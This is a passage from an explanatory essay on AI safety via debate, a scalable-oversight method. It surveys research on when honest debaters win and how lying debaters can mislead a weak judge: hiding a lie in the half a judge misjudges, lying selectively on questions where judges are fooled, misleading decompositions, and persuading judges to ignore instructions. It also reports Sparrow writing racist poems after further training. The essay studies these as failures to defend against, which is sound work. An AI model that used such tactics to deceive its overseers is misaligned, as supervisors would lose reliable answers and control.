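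The debaters also need to be extremely capable. To choose the right half, Bob has to know the true count for each one. If Alice had claimed five primes in 1–8 and two in 9–16, and he had challenged the count for 9–16, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. If Alice puts her error in only one half each time and Bob has to guess which, he has a 1 in 16 chance of following the error to the end. In the version with 100 challenges, he has practically no chance. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and later work tries to relax that assumption.

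The judge in the example also accepted Alice's count for 1–8 only because Bob hadn't challenged it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects that when a debate covers an enormous calculation, the judge has to treat claims about large parts of it as true until a debater disputes them. The essay describes this as assuming that at least one debater is honest, and calls it strange behaviour for a human judge. According to the essay, a judge who instead assessed each claim on its merits would have to be able to check the winning answer directly. Debate would then reach only NP, and the extra rounds would serve to expose dishonest arguments.

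This objection doesn't invalidate the proof. Against an optimal opponent, it is reasonable to accept an unchallenged count, because the opponent would have attacked it if that would win. Even according to the essay, debate might reach PSPACE if both debaters play honestly. But the objection shows how much of the theorem's power comes from trusting the debaters to challenge the right things. A supervisor who isn't sure that they do has much less reason to believe the verdict.

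PSPACE also covers only questions with exact answers, such as a count of primes. No definition settles a question like "where should I go on vacation?" Even when people agree on the relevant facts, they may have no rule for combining them. When parts are simply added, a wrong total means that at least one part is wrong. Irving and colleagues say that halving works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like this, but may not give the right result in general. For example, someone weighing five studies of a drug might accept the summary of each one and still draw the wrong conclusion from all five.

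One reason to have two debaters is that the individual steps then don't have to be mathematical. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted adviser can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem if the judge can ask random questions. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this method needs an exact mathematical description of the problem. The general result fails if the calculation can consult a "black box", which gives answers without revealing how it reached them, and human judgment is a black box in this sense. Debate still works, because the two debaters can narrow their dispute to one consultation, which the judge can repeat.

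Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Their more modest conclusion is that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit what a system can learn to do. The limits could instead come from the size of the models and how well people can train them.

### When every step is plausible

Irving and colleagues point out that the halving method fails for processes that involve chance. In a fixed calculation, each step has one correct outcome, so a false result must come from at least one false step. In a random process, a step may have several possible outcomes, and Alice can choose the ones that suit her.

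Suppose the question is how a share price might typically move over 16 days, in a simulation where it rises or falls each day with equal probability. Alice presents a run in which it rises every day. This is very misleading, because the chance of such a run is 1 in 65,536. Bob's challenge splits the run into two halves of eight rises, each with a chance of 1 in 256. Further challenges narrow the dispute to four days of rises, with a chance of 1 in 16, and then to two, with a chance of 1 in 4. At the end, the judge has to decide only whether the price could have risen on one particular day, and it could. Each split makes the disputed part of Alice's story less improbable, whereas a false count of primes still leaves a false count to dispute after each split.

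One solution is to fix all the random outcomes in advance and include them in the question. Every step then has a single correct result, and the theorem applies again. Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play this version, especially when small changes early in the process have large effects later. The honest debater would have to work out exactly what follows from one particular list of random numbers.

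Bob could also look for a statistic that shows Alice's run is misleading. Sixteen rises in a row would be an obvious sign, but Irving and colleagues don't believe that every misleading run has one. Or he could present another plausible run that leads to a different conclusion, which would suggest that single runs can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a reasonable example, and Irving and colleagues left the problem open.

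Small errors in the probabilities cause similar trouble. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if a process has *T* steps, errors of around 1/*T* in each step's probabilities can add up to a large error in the final result. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of ruining it, and Alice says that no step can fail. Her error at each step is so small that a judge would need thousands of trials of a single step to notice it, yet the plan fails about 63% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later protocol has both debaters contribute to each random choice, so that neither can pick the outcome. It covers only calculations that are not too sensitive to such errors.

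## What the judge must be able to check

Applying the theorem to human judges, who make mistakes, requires an extra assumption called *single-step verifiability*, which is that the judge can correctly decide the last small claim to which the debaters reduce their dispute. Other methods of overseeing AI depend on something similar. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes the idea behind scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which supervisors can rely on human judgment.

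### Where the assumption enters

The judge must be right at two points. At the end of the debate, the judge has to settle the last small claim, which in the prime-counting example is whether 15 is prime. At every split along the way, the judge has to check that the smaller claims settle the larger one, which in this example means adding two numbers. If the judge skips the addition, Alice can claim that there are seven primes up to 16, with four in the lower half and two in the upper half. Both of those counts are true, so Bob has no false half to challenge, and Alice wins with a false total.

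Few questions are as easy to check as addition. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that the team ran at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who found the physics confusing. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

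One of their puzzles shows how this could work. An ice cube with a big pocket of air inside floats in a glass of water. Does the water level fall, rise or stay the same as the ice melts? It stays the same, but a liar could argue that it falls because the bubble makes the cube bigger, the air escapes when the cube melts, and ice shrinks as it turns into water. The judge could look up all three statements and find them true. The mistake is assuming that the cube's size determines the water level. The level depends on how much water the floating cube pushes aside, which depends on the cube's weight, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing.

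The honest debater can attack the breakdown itself. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues settled on, a debater may object either to a particular claim or to the overall structure of an argument, and the next round is about one of the disputed objections. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round, so an argument about whether a breakdown is sound still has to end in something the judge can decide. Here that might be the claim that a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. Accepting this claim lets the judge see why the liar's three statements are irrelevant, but a judge who doesn't know it and can't test it has to choose between two confidently argued accounts of buoyancy.

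The judge also has to know what the last claim means. The debaters had only 250 characters for each argument, often about concepts that were new to the judge. Barnes and colleagues found that when a claim was challenged, the dishonest debater could pretend to have meant whatever was most convenient. They then let each debater question saved copies of the opponent to expose inconsistent answers.

### A coin that nobody reveals

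Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. Suppose Alice says heads and Bob says tails. Alice can add that she saw it land and describe the portrait facing upwards, but Bob can describe the other side just as vividly. Each detail is another claim the judge can't check, so however long they argue, the judge has no reason to believe one over the other.

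Alice may know how the coin landed, but this doesn't help her, and neither would more intelligence or time, because the judge has nothing to compare her claims with. The reward goes to whichever debater sounds more convincing, and Bob can practise that as much as she can. Without single-step verifiability, the rest of the case for debate also fails. Bob's lie is no harder to defend than the truth, so honesty gives neither debater an advantage and training doesn't favour it.

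In other games, the judge can see something that settles the debate, such as a pixel in the cat-and-dog game or the final score in Go, which Kovařík and Carey also treat as a debate. For questions about a long document or a very large image, Irving and colleagues propose letting the debaters reveal small parts of it, as long as they can't fake what they reveal. Some later experiments use verified quotations in the same way.

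In the hidden coin example, the best outcome would be for the debaters to admit that they can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues propose telling the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the second condition, debaters could avoid every difficult question. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could respond by naming an advantage of Bali. Alice would then need to name an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't weigh against it, and if she couldn't, Bob could win.

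They give another example in which the debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win a long game. Alice says the game will go on too long for them to find out. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, the judge can see that Alice was right. The judge only has to check whether the game is over, not who would eventually win.

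Supervisors would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss an unjustified claim of ignorance that the opponent failed to expose.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

A judge who correctly answers 99.9% of a large number of small test questions may still be easy for a liar to beat.

Suppose the debaters can split a claim in two, split each half in two, and so on for 20 levels. The full argument ends in 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, small claims. A judge who is wrong about one claim in a thousand would misjudge about 1,049 of them. The judge has to decide only one of these claims in each debate. The liar chooses where to put the lie, so the judge may be wrong more often than the one debate in a thousand we would expect if the debaters reached that claim at random.

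In a hypothetical debate, Alice counts the primes up to 1,048,576, and the judge's only mistake is to believe that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. Alice adds one to the true total. Whenever Bob challenges her, she gives the true count for the half of the range that doesn't include 91 and adds one to the count for the half that does, so her counts always add up. Bob follows the false count through 20 challenges to the number 91, where the judge decides in Alice's favour. She can win this way every time, even though Bob plays perfectly and the judge is right about all the other numbers.

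A dishonest Bob could use the same mistake against an honest Alice. He would keep challenging her true counts until she had to defend the statement that 91 is not prime.

The next table shows how accurate the judge must be to leave no such openings, if its mistakes are independent and equally likely for all 1,048,576 claims.

| Chance of misjudging each claim | Expected number of misjudged claims | Chance that the judge misjudges at least one |
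|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.05 | 65% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Even a judge who is wrong about only one claim in a million probably makes at least one mistake that a liar can exploit. The table also leaves out the 1,048,575 splits above those claims. The judge can make mistakes there too, whenever checking a split takes more than arithmetic.

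These figures describe the worst case, in which the liar knows which claims the judge gets wrong, those mistakes help the liar, and a single false claim at the bottom can change the conclusion. An exact count, for example, changes when one of its parts changes. Other conclusions can still hold despite a few errors, and some later debate rules rely on this property, which researchers call stability.

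A mistake also matters only if further argument can't correct it. In a real debate, Bob could tell the judge that 7 × 13 = 91, and a judge who can multiply would then change the verdict. This is why Irving and colleagues end a debate when one debater resigns, having concluded that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure of the answer. A test of the judge's accuracy should therefore measure the mistakes that remain after a capable opponent has tried to correct them.

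In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, liars found mistakes of this kind. In one version, the judge (an image classifier) saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were random, the judge's mistakes were scattered fairly randomly among the digits. When debaters chose the pixels, successful liars tended to claim the digit was an 8 or a 9, and could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

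Being able to check some facts can make a judge less accurate. A liar can fill an argument with true statements that have little to do with the question. If the judge looks one up and finds it correct, the liar seems more trustworthy, although the argument hasn't improved. An honest debater may seem less trustworthy if the judge happens to check a statement that is right about everything important but gets a date wrong. To benefit from checking facts, the judge also has to know which ones the answer depends on.

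### Mistakes that voting can and can't correct

Some mistakes are random. A judge may misread a sentence or lose concentration, and get the same claim right the next day. Repetition and voting work well against such mistakes. If each judge has an 80% chance of being right about a claim, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 judges will be right about 98.8% of the time.

Other mistakes are systematic, meaning that people repeatedly err in the same direction. Suppose the claim involves a common misconception, so that each judge has an 80% chance of being wrong. The majority of 11 judges will then be wrong about 98.8% of the time, and adding more judges makes this worse. Asking the same AI judge repeatedly doesn't help either if it learned the misconception in training.

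Irving and colleagues are particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of whether it is logically valid. Alice may open with a false statement that the judge already believes. To refute it, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and since a debate follows only one line of argument, he can't establish each of them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

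Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies. Supervisors could look for people less prone to the bias, which psychologists had been able to predict partly from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions may also matter, since people can score higher on science tests when the instructions focus on what they know instead of what they believe. Studies of time pressure had produced conflicting results. Irving and colleagues also list majority voting, but it can help only if most voters don't share the bias. If these remedies fail, it might be enough to find out which kinds of question people judge badly and not rely on debate for those.

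But Irving and colleagues expect optimal debaters to try to influence the judge's biases. They say this would improve the verdicts if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and make them worse otherwise. So the outcome also depends on whether an honest debater or a liar is better at influencing how the judge thinks, which the theorem does not establish.

A false answer may also have the advantage of being simpler than the true one. For example, everyday experience suggests that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and the correct theory takes much longer to explain. But the honest debater doesn't have to explain the whole theory. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy objects fall faster, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should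 also fall faster. The judge can see that both can't be true, and that something is wrong with the simple answer.

This works because the false theory contradicts itself in a way that anyone can follow. Other false theories are consistent with everything the judge knows. To refute one of those, the honest debater has to teach the judge something new, and the judge has to be willing to hear the whole explanation.

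### Claims the judge doesn't understand

Sometimes the judge has no opinion about the last claim because it contains concepts the judge has never met. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that is new to the judge. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that this lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they are arguing about a single inference, which might look like this:

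1. A certain forgetful functor has the free functor from sets to groups as its left adjoint.
2. Every forgetful functor is unique.
3. The left adjoint of any functor is unique.
4. Therefore, the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

The terms come from category theory, an abstract part of mathematics. Alice accepts the first three statements but says the fourth is false. A judge who knows some basic mathematics can reject her objection without knowing what a functor is, because the argument has the same form as "this is the left shoe of a pair; there is only one such pair; each pair has only one left shoe; so there is only one such shoe."

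Alice said at the start that Lemma 23.8 was the *first* mistake in the proof, which committed her to accepting everything before it, so she can't now reject the earlier statements one after another. The debaters can therefore reduce a disagreement about thousands of pages to one inference without first teaching the judge the subject.

Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this example unsettling. They ask whether people are good at checking logic when they don't understand the words, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. A debater could do this with the word "unique". In category theory, it often means that any two candidates are equivalent in a precise sense, so there may be many of them. A liar could use this technical sense in one line and the ordinary sense in the next, and the argument would still look valid. To expose the trick, the honest debater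 would have to explain the difference to a judge who doesn't know the subject.

A debate may also be too long to follow, even if each step is clear. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory the judge could still check it piece by piece, as a novice can check the moves of a Go game one at a time before counting the score. But Irving and colleagues suspect that people who judged arguments this way would make more mistakes.

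They also suggest a practical test, asking the judge for an opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debaters haven't reached a claim that the judge can settle. A judge whose opinion has stopped changing may still be wrong, so the test can reveal some failures but can't show that a debate has succeeded.

### Expert intuition and weak evidence

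The judge may understand a claim but have no access to the reasons for it. An experienced doctor can sometimes tell that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. Suppose two AI systems with far more experience than the doctor disagree about the patient. If neither can explain its impression, the debate ends with one saying that the patient looks ill and the other saying the opposite. As with the hidden coin, the judge can't check which is right.

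Barnes and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a question about slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly showed the correct answer, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it. They decided to avoid such questions because they don't expect debate to work when a debater can only point to evidence for an answer and can't explain why it is true.

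That excludes a great deal of human expertise. Irving and colleagues say that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. AI systems might also use reasoning methods unfamiliar to everyone. A debater relying on such a method would first have to convince the judge that it was sound, which Irving and colleagues say might be impossible. A record of past successes could help. The judge might reasonably trust an unexplained diagnosis from a system whose earlier diagnoses had nearly all been right. But such a record exists only for questions whose answers eventually become known, and supervisors need debate most for questions whose answers do not.

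Weak evidence is difficult for a different reason. The judge may be able to check every piece and still not know how strong the evidence is as a whole. Suppose each of ten clues would, on its own, double the odds that a theory is true. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. If they all come from a single source, they amount to one clue and only double the odds. Two debaters who agree about every clue but disagree about whether the clues are independent could therefore differ by a factor of 512.

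If the clues share a single source, the honest debater can point it out. More often, they overlap partly and in several ways, so the judge has to estimate how much. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They say debate may not solve the problem because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

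Irving and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which debaters state how confident they are in each point and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Without this rule, a liar could defeat a good case by attacking its weakest clue, since a debater normally needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. Even with the rule, the judge has to decide how much confidence all ten clues justify together. Irving and colleagues say experiments would be needed before anyone could trust such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

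### A judge who prefers to answer a different question

Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that even a judge who can decide the last claim may vote on some other basis. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that the world will be better off if the judge picks his answer. The judge's instructions are to pick the response that best answers the question, but a judge who cares mainly about consequences may think that preventing a catastrophe is more important than following the instructions.

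A commenter on the post objects that the judge could call 4 the correct answer and still use Bob's idea. Collman doubts this would be enough, because the verdict also affects training, and rewarding Bob would encourage the system to offer more ideas like his. Bob could answer the question first and then add his idea. But if answers have a length limit, Collman expects the most valuable use of the space to have little to do with the question.

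Collman considers several fixes. Developers could throw away the answers from debates judged by people and use only those from debates judged by a model. But people would still have a reason to reward Bob, because their verdicts would shape future answers. Developers could look for judges who always follow rules, but a skilled debater might talk them out of it. Allowing only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers would remove most of the problem in practice, but it would make the system much less useful. Collman thinks judges who see only one small part of a debate would be less affected, because they might see the conclusion that they should break the rules without seeing the argument for it.

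Collman accepts that a system that always provided the most valuable information it had would be a good "problem" to have if training were perfect, but is more worried about what happens while training is imperfect. Supervisors might limit debate to questions that people are known to judge well. That would not help much if the debaters could switch to a topic on which the judge was easy to mislead. A miraculous solution to a terrible problem might be such a topic.

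Collman is more than 99% confident that this is a problem for optimal play before a human judge who cares about consequences, but calls the practical implications more speculative. They depend on how easily real debaters can persuade a carefully chosen judge to ignore the instructions. Collman suggests researchers might be able to test this. The argument shows that being able to check small claims is not enough, because the judge must also be willing to vote accordingly. It doesn't show that people are unable to check them.

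### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

Irving returned to the problem of systematic error in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He treats human judgment as a function *H* that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. He assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

In his proposed debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to defeat her. Bob may mark as unreliable up to a fraction ε of the questions the judge could face. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives errors in up to that fraction of the judge's answers, wherever they occur.

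The new rule stops liars from exploiting the judge's mistakes, but the judge can no longer confirm the exact answer. For example, there are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576. If ε is one in a thousand, Bob can overrule the judge on 1,048 numbers. Suppose Alice claims 82,026 and tries to exploit the judge's mistake about 91. Bob overrules that answer and wins. But he can also defeat the true total by replacing one correct answer with a false one. Alice therefore has to make a looser claim, such as "there are at least 80,000 primes". Bob can't defeat that claim, because he can remove at most 1,048 primes from the count, which leaves 80,977.

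Bob may want to mark far too many questions to list. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the debaters can ask Cliff whether Bob rejects the judge's answer. They reset Cliff after each question so that his answers can't depend on how the debate is going. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff must have worked out a great deal in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

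It is also unclear which questions ε should be measured over. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters could learn to steer their disputes towards strange questions, nearly all from that one in a thousand. The judge could then be wrong in almost every debate, even though the original assumption was true. Supervisors can see which questions trained debaters put to the judge by reading the debates, but they still have to make an assumption about how often the judge answers those questions correctly.

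More capable debaters could again change the questions a judge faces. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving said that AI companies have no data from beyond the transition to superhuman systems. He recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had become fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when answering factual questions. After its developers also trained it to write poetry, it readily produced racist poems. An AI judge trained on today's debates could fail in a similar way on questions unlike any in its training.

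One reader of the 2025 post doubted that many useful claims would survive Bob's objections. The reader imagined a debate about whether a particular program will ever stop running, with a judge who can normally answer this for any program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs are relevant to the question, so Bob could overrule the judge on all the relevant ones. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the answer without the judge's help.

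Another comment asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the important questions have no known answers to check people's judgments against. A reply suggested that a larger team with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers, which would give some idea of the error rate if the supervisors knew which questions to sample. The reply also suggested setting ε by trial and error. Developers would increase it until the system stopped making progress on useful work, such as AI safety research, and then reduce it slightly. The reply conceded that this "isn't amazing". This method finds the largest error rate the system can allow for while remaining useful, and the judges' real error rate could be higher.

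## What it means for honesty to be the equilibrium

Even with a judge who can settle the last small claim, the debaters need a reason to be honest. The game is supposed to provide one, by the following argument:

1. Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a false one.
2. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other.
3. Every lie has a reply that defeats it in front of the judge, and the truth has no such reply.
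4. A debater who lies therefore loses to an honest opponent, so a debater who wants to win tells the truth.

When the rules treat both debaters alike, each wins half the time in equilibrium. Suppose every lying strategy wins less than half of its debates against an honest opponent. No equilibrium can then include a liar, because the liar's opponent could switch to honesty and win more than half the time. Every Nash equilibrium would therefore be honest, as Irving and colleagues hoped. If the best lying strategy exactly ties with honesty, honest play is still an equilibrium, but there may also be dishonest ones.

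### Choosing the answers and dividing the reward

Whether both debaters can choose the truth depends on when they answer. If Alice answers first and gives the best answer, Bob can hope to beat her only by defending a worse one, a problem Abram Demski describes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the equilibrium that developers want, Alice is honest and Bob looks for a plausible lie. Bob expects to lose anyway, so lying doesn't leave him worse off. Even a tool that detected lies inside an AI system might not help, because penalising Bob for lying would penalise him for doing what that equilibrium requires of him.

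Kovařík and Carey avoid this by having the debaters in their model choose their answers simultaneously, so both can give the true one. Rohin Shah, who discussed the essay with Demski in its comments, adds that if debaters do take turns, developers could still use the system that answers first. The premise fails completely when researchers assign the answers. Such experiments can test whether a winning reply to a lie exists, but not whether a debater would choose to lie.

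Small changes to the reward can also remove the incentive to point out an opponent's mistakes. Demski quotes an example from Vojtěch Kovařík in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if confusion means both debaters lose. Rewarding both debaters when both answers look good has a similar effect, since each can then benefit from ignoring the other's mistakes.

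Even if all the premises hold, an honest winner can choose which truths to tell and slightly bias its estimates. To limit this, Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for biases that persist over many rounds, which would give the judge more work.

### Three strengths of guarantee

If every lie has a winning reply, one honest strategy may work against all lies, or each lie may need its own reply. Researchers prove guarantees of different strengths, which also differ in how much the honest debater has to know about its opponent.

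| Guarantee | What it promises | What the honest debater must know about its opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | Honesty is the best choice whatever the opponent does | Nothing |
| Nash equilibrium | Honesty is the best choice against an opponent who is playing its own equilibrium strategy | That the opponent is playing that strategy |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | Once a liar has committed to a strategy, some reply beats it | Which lying strategy the opponent has chosen |

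An example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* helps show the difference. Alice claims that an assumption in a research project is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. Suppose she says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a lie is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If he does this 16 times, the chance that he misses every lie is below 1%. This plan works whichever papers Alice lied about, so Bob doesn't need to know her strategy. The plan is also dominant for practical purposes, because it nearly always wins against every liar and no other plan can do much better.

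Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her, and she is lying about one. A random check has a 2% chance of finding the lie. If she lies about the same paper in every debate, Bob can learn to check that paper and win. But he will start losing as soon as she moves the lie to another paper, so his winning reply depends on her strategy. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, every lying strategy has a winning reply. This example doesn't meet that standard, because no single check reliably catches an Alice who picks a new paper at random each time. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* addresses this by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on individual papers.

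The stronger guarantee is that a single honest strategy *b* beats every lying strategy *a*, or ∃*b* ∀*a* (*b* beats *a*) in the notation of the complexity argument. The weaker guarantee, ∀*a* ∃*b* (*b* beats *a*), allows the winning honest strategy to depend on the lying strategy it faces.

Honesty can also be a Nash equilibrium without being dominant. Suppose an honest debater wins 50% of its debates against another honest debater and 70% against a careless one, while a liar wins 40% and 90% against the same opponents. When both debaters are honest, neither has a reason to start lying, since that would lower its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. But against a careless opponent, lying is better. Knowing that honesty is a Nash equilibrium therefore helps little in predicting what a debater will do while its opponents are still weak.

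*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves a Stackelberg result in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. If she answers falsely on a fraction γ (gamma) of questions, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to 1 − γ times what she could have earned by being honest, apart from small error terms. Lying on a tenth of the questions would therefore reduce her reward by about a tenth. An Alice who maximises her reward will lie on few questions, but the result doesn't identify which ones.

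### Why an average win rate is not enough

Suppose honest debaters win 90% of their debates against liars on 70 questions and 20% on another 30. On average they win (70 × 90% + 30 × 20%) / 100 = 69% of the time. This high average doesn't make honesty the best strategy on every question. Liars win 80% of the debates on those 30 questions, so a debater who can recognise them is more likely to win by lying.

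A debater who is honest on the 70 questions and lies on the 30 will also beat one who is always honest. They split the 70 evenly, and the selective liar wins 80% of the 30, which gives it 35 + 24 = 59 wins in 100 debates. Training that rewards winning would favour the selective liar, and the supervisor would receive false answers to 30 questions without knowing which ones.

If honesty instead won 69% of debates on every question, it would be the better strategy on all of them. Yet an experiment with one debate per question would produce about 69 honest wins in either case. With the uneven questions, the honest side would lose about 24 debates on the 30 hard questions and seven on the others. Researchers couldn't tell from the total which losses were bad luck and which came from lies that usually win. To find out, they would have to repeat debates on the same question or compare win rates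 for different kinds of question.

The average matters more if the debaters can't tell the two kinds of question apart, because they then have to use the same policy for all 100, and honesty beats lying 69% of the time. But better debaters will probably be better at recognising questions on which the judge is easy to fool.

Proofs can have the same weakness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contrasts its own guarantee, which covers each question, with an earlier one that allows dishonesty on a small fraction of questions. Debaters who were honest on 99% of a million questions could still lie on 10,000, possibly including the few that the supervisor most needed answered correctly.

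### When optimal play gives a false answer

Kovařík and Carey judge a debate design by its *debate error*, the distance between the winning answer and the true one when both debaters play optimally. They usually consider the worst case, but they also calculate averages over possible worlds.

"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" examines when the error is small using *feature debate*, a game in which debaters can only reveal true facts. The debaters know every fact. Each first answers a question with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a machine works. The judge updates an estimate after each revealed fact, and the debater whose answer is closer to the final estimate scores more. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each fact is, but treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them.

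If each debater is even one turn short of revealing every relevant fact, the error can be as large as possible. This can happen because the two sides may need arguments of different lengths. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts do, and the judge gives each part an even chance of working. In fact all ten work, but each debater has only five turns. Alice reveals five working parts, while Bob talks about irrelevant facts. The judge now sees a 1 in 32 chance that the other five all work, so Bob wins with the false answer that the machine is broken.

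In other debates, the judge's opinion never settles. Suppose the question is whether the number of faulty parts, out of ten, is odd or even. The judge thinks each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, but all of them are. Every time a debater reveals a fault, the judge is more than 90% confident that there are no others and changes sides. If each debater has four turns, whoever speaks last wins.

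A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's turns. Bob might reveal a warning light that seems to prove the machine is broken, and Alice might need three turns to show that the light is faulty. If Bob has several such facts, Alice runs out of turns before she can explain them all.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a test for some of these failures that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Supervisors can hold the same debate twice, reversing the order in which the debaters speak. Suppose optimal debaters lead the judge to an estimate of 30% in one order and 90% in the other. These estimates are 60 percentage points apart, so at least one must be wrong by 30 points or more, even though both debaters played optimally. A small difference is much less informative than a large one, because the judge can reach the same wrong estimate in either order, as in the example of the ten working parts.

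The model is easier to analyse when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because the judge can multiply their effects on the odds. The debaters then reveal their strongest evidence first, and the speaking order doesn't matter. But a short debate can be misleading. Suppose the judge starts undecided, 20 facts each multiply the odds of "yes" by 1.5, and three facts each divide them by 4. Together they favour "yes" by about 52 to 1, or 98%. If each debater has three turns, the judge ends up about 19 to 1 against. Both debaters can predict this, so the best answer for each is about 5%, far below the 98% that all the facts support. The judge would lean towards "yes" only if each debater had at least 11 turns.

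Short debates work better if each fact matters less than the one before by a known amount. Kovařík and Carey analyse a case in which each fact matters half as much as the one before and each statement reveals one binary digit of a fact. With 25 turns per debater, the error is at most 1/32 of the largest possible difference between answers.

Feature debate leaves out some of the ways an honest debater could save time, such as making a broad claim that the opponent must either accept or challenge. It also leaves out some of the ways a dishonest debater could win, including bribes and threats. Kovařík and Carey point out that a threat can work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it.

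### Who gets the last word

Order matters in the 2018 holiday example too. Bob would win if the debate ended after two statements, Alice after three, and Bob again after four. Continuing until one debater resigns avoids stopping at an arbitrary point. This rule favours the truth if the honest debater eventually makes a point that has no convincing false reply.

Demski worries that there may be no such point. Perhaps every argument, however good, has some false reply that convinces the judge until the other debater answers it. A losing debater would then have no reason to resign, because resigning would mean certain defeat, while continuing would give it about an even chance of getting the last word. Debates would run to their time limit, and the final speaker would win.

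Demski's first solution was to drop the zero-sum rule and use the scoring rule that gives one point for a convincing reply but deducts two if the opponent refutes it. With a penalty of only one point, a debater could still gain by lying. If there is a 10% chance that the debate ends before the opponent can answer, a lie would earn an average of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points, even against an opponent who refutes every lie it can. With the double penalty, the same lie earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, so a beaten debater does better to concede.

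Shah replied that the larger penalty also discourages honest debaters, who may let a lie stand if they expect their opponent to answer a refutation with another convincing lie. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, and that the scheme would work only if the chance of a convincing false reply was below 50% in every case. He also conceded that he had not given much of an argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring.

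Shah defends the ordinary zero-sum game on the condition that arguments end. A losing debater can keep talking and still lose. If the honest debater can always reach a point with no convincing false reply before time runs out, honesty always wins and is the only equilibrium. But Shah doubts that every question has an argument that fits within a fixed length. And if every true argument has a convincing false reply, Shah says, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because true and false statements would work in exactly the same way for the debaters.

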